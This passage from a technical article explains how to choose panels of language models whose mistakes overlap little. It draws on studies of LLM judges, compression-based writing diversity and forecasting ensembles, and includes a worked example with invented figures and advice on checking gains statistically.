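Differences in accuracy explain part of the gap between 0.78 and 0.52. Two judges with accuracies of 62% and 52% can't have a κ above about 0.80, whereas κ for Gemma and Qwen 27B, which were almost equally accurate, could have been close to 1. Comparing Gemma with the smallest judge's larger relative avoids this problem, because the two had nearly the same accuracy. The relative and Gemma gave the right verdict on 20 and 22 of the smallest judge's 114 mistakes, respectively, so changing the family made practically no difference when accuracy was matched.

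Accuracy doesn't explain the legal result either, because the nine experts' accuracies were within five percentage points of one another. A likelier reason for the different results is that the fact-checking judges could answer "not enough information", which Qwen 27B did on 151 claims and Qwen 9B on 93. In one case, the evidence described two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque but didn't include the names given in the claim. Qwen 27B and Gemma both answered "not enough information", while Qwen 9B accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had. The legal experts had to answer yes or no, and their prompts stated that about half the correct answers were yes and half were no, which discouraged them from all leaning towards the same answer.

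The fact-checking result may also depend on the setup. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the judge's prompt with Qwen 9B, and they ran every model compressed and with reasoning switched off. A prompt that encouraged the larger models to decide might have changed both their accuracy and their overlap.

Nemotron corrected only 15 of Qwen 9B's mistakes and was wrong on 102 claims that Qwen 9B got right. It therefore seems a poor partner for Qwen 9B, even though the κ between them is low (0.28) and Nemotron contains state-space layers.

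Model family is an unreliable guide to whether models make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found only slightly higher error correlations within families than across them. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) found a much larger difference on MMLU, with correlations of about 0.7–0.8 within families and 0.4–0.5 across them. The models have to be tested on a new task to find out which pattern applies.

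### Differently written answers

Builders without labelled questions might compare how models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose using a file compressor to compare patterns in the models' text. They found that similarity in the meaning of the models' answers was a weak predictor of shared mistakes.

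A compressor shortens a text by exploiting its regularities. If x and y have many regularities in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one. With C(x) as the compressed length of x and xy as the two texts joined, the *normalised compression distance* is

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose x compresses to 400 bytes and y to 500. If the joined text compresses to 900 bytes, the compressor found no shared patterns and the distance is 1. If it compresses to 700, the distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6.

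Two texts can also compress well together just because they have similar character frequencies. Tieman and Markou therefore scrambled the order of the bytes in every answer, measured the distances again and used a regression to predict the original distances from the new ones. The part the regression could not predict reflects the order of the text, and they call it *inferred generative-process diversity*. Despite its name, the measure cannot show how a model produced a text, because it uses only the finished text.

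They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, then gave the models questions from ten unrelated benchmarks. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer among the questions that at least one got wrong, corrected for chance.

Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer mistakes. The average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared mistakes was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after the researchers controlled for similarity of meaning and the two models' accuracy. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. The chance-corrected rate of shared mistakes fell from 0.167 in the group of pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 in the group that wrote least alike. When the researchers grouped pairs by similarity of meaning instead,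 the rate hardly changed, from 0.141 to 0.139.

A fall of nearly half is large for a measure that needs no answer key. But a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank, so the measure is a poor predictor of how many mistakes any single pair shares. The result also depends on the correction for scrambled text. Without it, pairs with a greater compression distance shared slightly more mistakes, with a correlation of 0.101. Tieman and Markou use this reversal to justify the correction, so the measure needs to be tested on models that weren't used to design it.

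The main analysis does not control for developer or model family. Models may write alike and share mistakes because they are related, in which case the compressor might mostly be detecting which models are related. That could still be useful when developers hide where a model came from. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models improves an ensemble.

### Past mistakes

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* tested selection by past mistakes more directly, choosing ensembles on some MMLU questions and scoring them on others. Its method adds one model at a time, favouring models whose answers provide new information about the correct answer. On the questions not used for selection, the five-model ensemble had an error rate of 16.3%, slightly lower than the 17.0% for the five most accurate models.

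Selecting by accuracy alone gave four OpenAI models in a row, while the new method picked two OpenAI models and then Qwen3-235B, which ranked fifth. A rival method that put more weight on avoiding overlap added GPT-4.1-nano, which ranked eleventh and was only 66.8% accurate.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can be valuable to a forecasting ensemble without being the best forecaster. The researchers used 113 yes-or-no questions about world events from a Metaculus tournament and five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to forecast. They tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one.

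The best ensemble combined two forecasts from the specially trained model with one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Scores were on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The best ensemble without Grok scored about 1.7 points lower. Leaving out the specially trained model lowered the score by 0.6 points, and leaving out Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok ranked only third by itself, but Gemini, GPT-5 and Kimi made very similar forecasts, and Grok's differed more from theirs.

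Gemini and GPT-5 were easy to replace partly because each could substitute for the other. Grok had no substitute among the five, so its value would probably fall if the pool included a similar model. The comparison also measured how much the forecasts differed rather than how correlated their errors were, and a forecast can differ from the others because it is wrong.

The 1.7-point difference is uncertain because Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to choose the teams and to score them, and they give no margin of error. A few questions could account for the whole difference. If Grok's forecast raised the team's probability for the actual outcome from 30% to 46%, the team would gain about 62 points on that question, and three such questions would account for nearly all of the difference. The researchers trust the ranking more than the exact figures.

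When a task allows many different wrong answers, counting only right and wrong discards useful information. *Error Diversity Matters* (Shayegh, Lee and colleagues, 2024) showed this with older programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. The paper distinguishes models that succeed on different items from models that make different mistakes on the same item. Choosing programs by accuracy alone gave an ensemble that scored 63.8%, slightly below the best single program's 64.3%. Adding a measure of diversity based only on whether answers were right or wrong raised the score to 65.8%, and a measure that also counted differences between wrong answers raised it to 67.3%. Testing candidate ensembles on labelled sentences worked about as well, at 67.8%.

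### A worked selection

Suppose a firm wants a panel of models to answer yes-or-no questions about its contracts. It has 2,500 real questions with carefully checked answers. It uses 500 to choose the panel and sets the other 2,000 aside. It runs five models with the prompts and documents they would use in practice, then calculates each model's accuracy and the φ between every pair (all numbers here are invented):

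| Model | Accuracy | φ with A | φ with B | φ with C | φ with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | – | | | |
| B | 89% | 0.74 | – | | |
| C | 88% | 0.39 | 0.40 | – | |
| D | 85% | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 | – |
| E | 70% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The table suggests that A and B are close to duplicates and that E is independent but weak. Pairwise correlations don't determine how well three models would vote, so the firm counts the votes of all ten possible panels of three, and of all five models together:

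| Panel | Average φ | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | – | 90.0% |
| A, B, C (the three most accurate) | 0.51 | 89.6% |
| C, D, E (the lowest φ) | 0.11 | 89.0% |
| B, C, D | 0.30 | 91.2% |
| A, C, D | 0.29 | 91.8% |
| All five | 0.25 | 91.6% |

Choosing by accuracy alone or by φ alone gives a panel worse than model A. The best panel is A, C and D, whose members are all fairly accurate and only moderately correlated.

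The panel's lead over A is still uncertain. The vote corrects 17 of A's mistakes but introduces 8 new ones. If the panel were no better than A, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time, and more often if the panel was chosen as the best of several. The firm therefore tests only this panel on the 2,000 questions it set aside. There the vote corrects 60 mistakes and introduces 36, so the gain is 1.2 points instead of 1.8. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

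Small tests can't detect gains of this size. If the panel and the best model differ on 5% of questions, reliably detecting a gain of 1.2 points takes about 2,700 questions. Pavlíček and colleagues used 300 claims, too few to reliably detect even a three-point difference in any of their comparisons. The firm also has to measure its sample size in questions, not votes, because models share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when they ignored shared errors. They advise using trusted examples to choose the voting method as well, since different patterns of shared error favour different methods.

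Every comparison of ensembles should include the best single model. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a second stage in which some models quote evidence and another, the auditor, decides what each quotation shows. With Qwen 27B supplying the quotations and Qwen 9B as auditor, this stage raised the Qwen 27B judge's accuracy by 10 points, more than any other combination. The judge then got 186 claims right, the same number as Qwen 9B alone. Running Qwen 9B five times with the evidence in a different order and taking the majority verdict gave 196 correct verdicts.

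The firm has to repeat the test whenever a developer updates one of the models. Suppose a new version of C is as accurate as A, at 90%, but makes most of the same mistakes, perhaps because its developer trained it on A's answers. If φ between the two rises to 0.76, the panel's accuracy could fall from 91.8% to 90.6% even though C improved and the other models didn't change.

### When an outside check adds more

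Any method that chooses among the models' answers has a maximum accuracy equal to the share of questions that at least one model gets right. *LLMs as a Jury* calculates this maximum with a hypothetical *oracle* that always picks a correct answer if there is one. The gap between the vote's accuracy and this maximum indicates what kind of check to add.

On the Colombian law questions, the vote fell about 14 percentage points short of the ceiling, although at least one model nearly always had the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends using better individual models or grounding answers in legal sources, rather than relying on consensus. Computer code can be checked with a test that runs each program, and arithmetic with a calculator, so a right answer can be selected even if only one model gave it.

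If no model has the right answer, the panel needs new information. A survey cited by Pavlíček and colleagues found that models can correct their mistakes when they receive reliable outside feedback. It found little good evidence that they can do so without it, except on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

Averaging the forecasts of several models can improve accuracy only a little. The accuracies and correlations that Spiro reports for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini imply that their average forecast would have had a mean squared error of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for Claude alone. The human forecasters on Metaculus had an error of 0.084. Much of the humans' advantage may come from information the models lacked, since each model received only the question and some background.

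A tool catches only the errors it was built to find. In the fact-checking study, software confirmed that every quotation appeared in the evidence. When the researchers withheld the relevant evidence, one panel still refuted the claim that a year as a vegan saves 365 animals, quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine but irrelevant to the claim. Qwen 9B accepted the quotation when it served as auditor, but Qwen 27B did not.

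Human reviewers can catch such mistakes, but many systems send them only the cases on which the models disagree. In the legal contest, all nine experts missed the difference between "all" and "any" in one question and agreed on the wrong answer. A reviewer who saw only disputed answers would not have seen that one, so the reviewer also needs a random sample of the unanimous answers.
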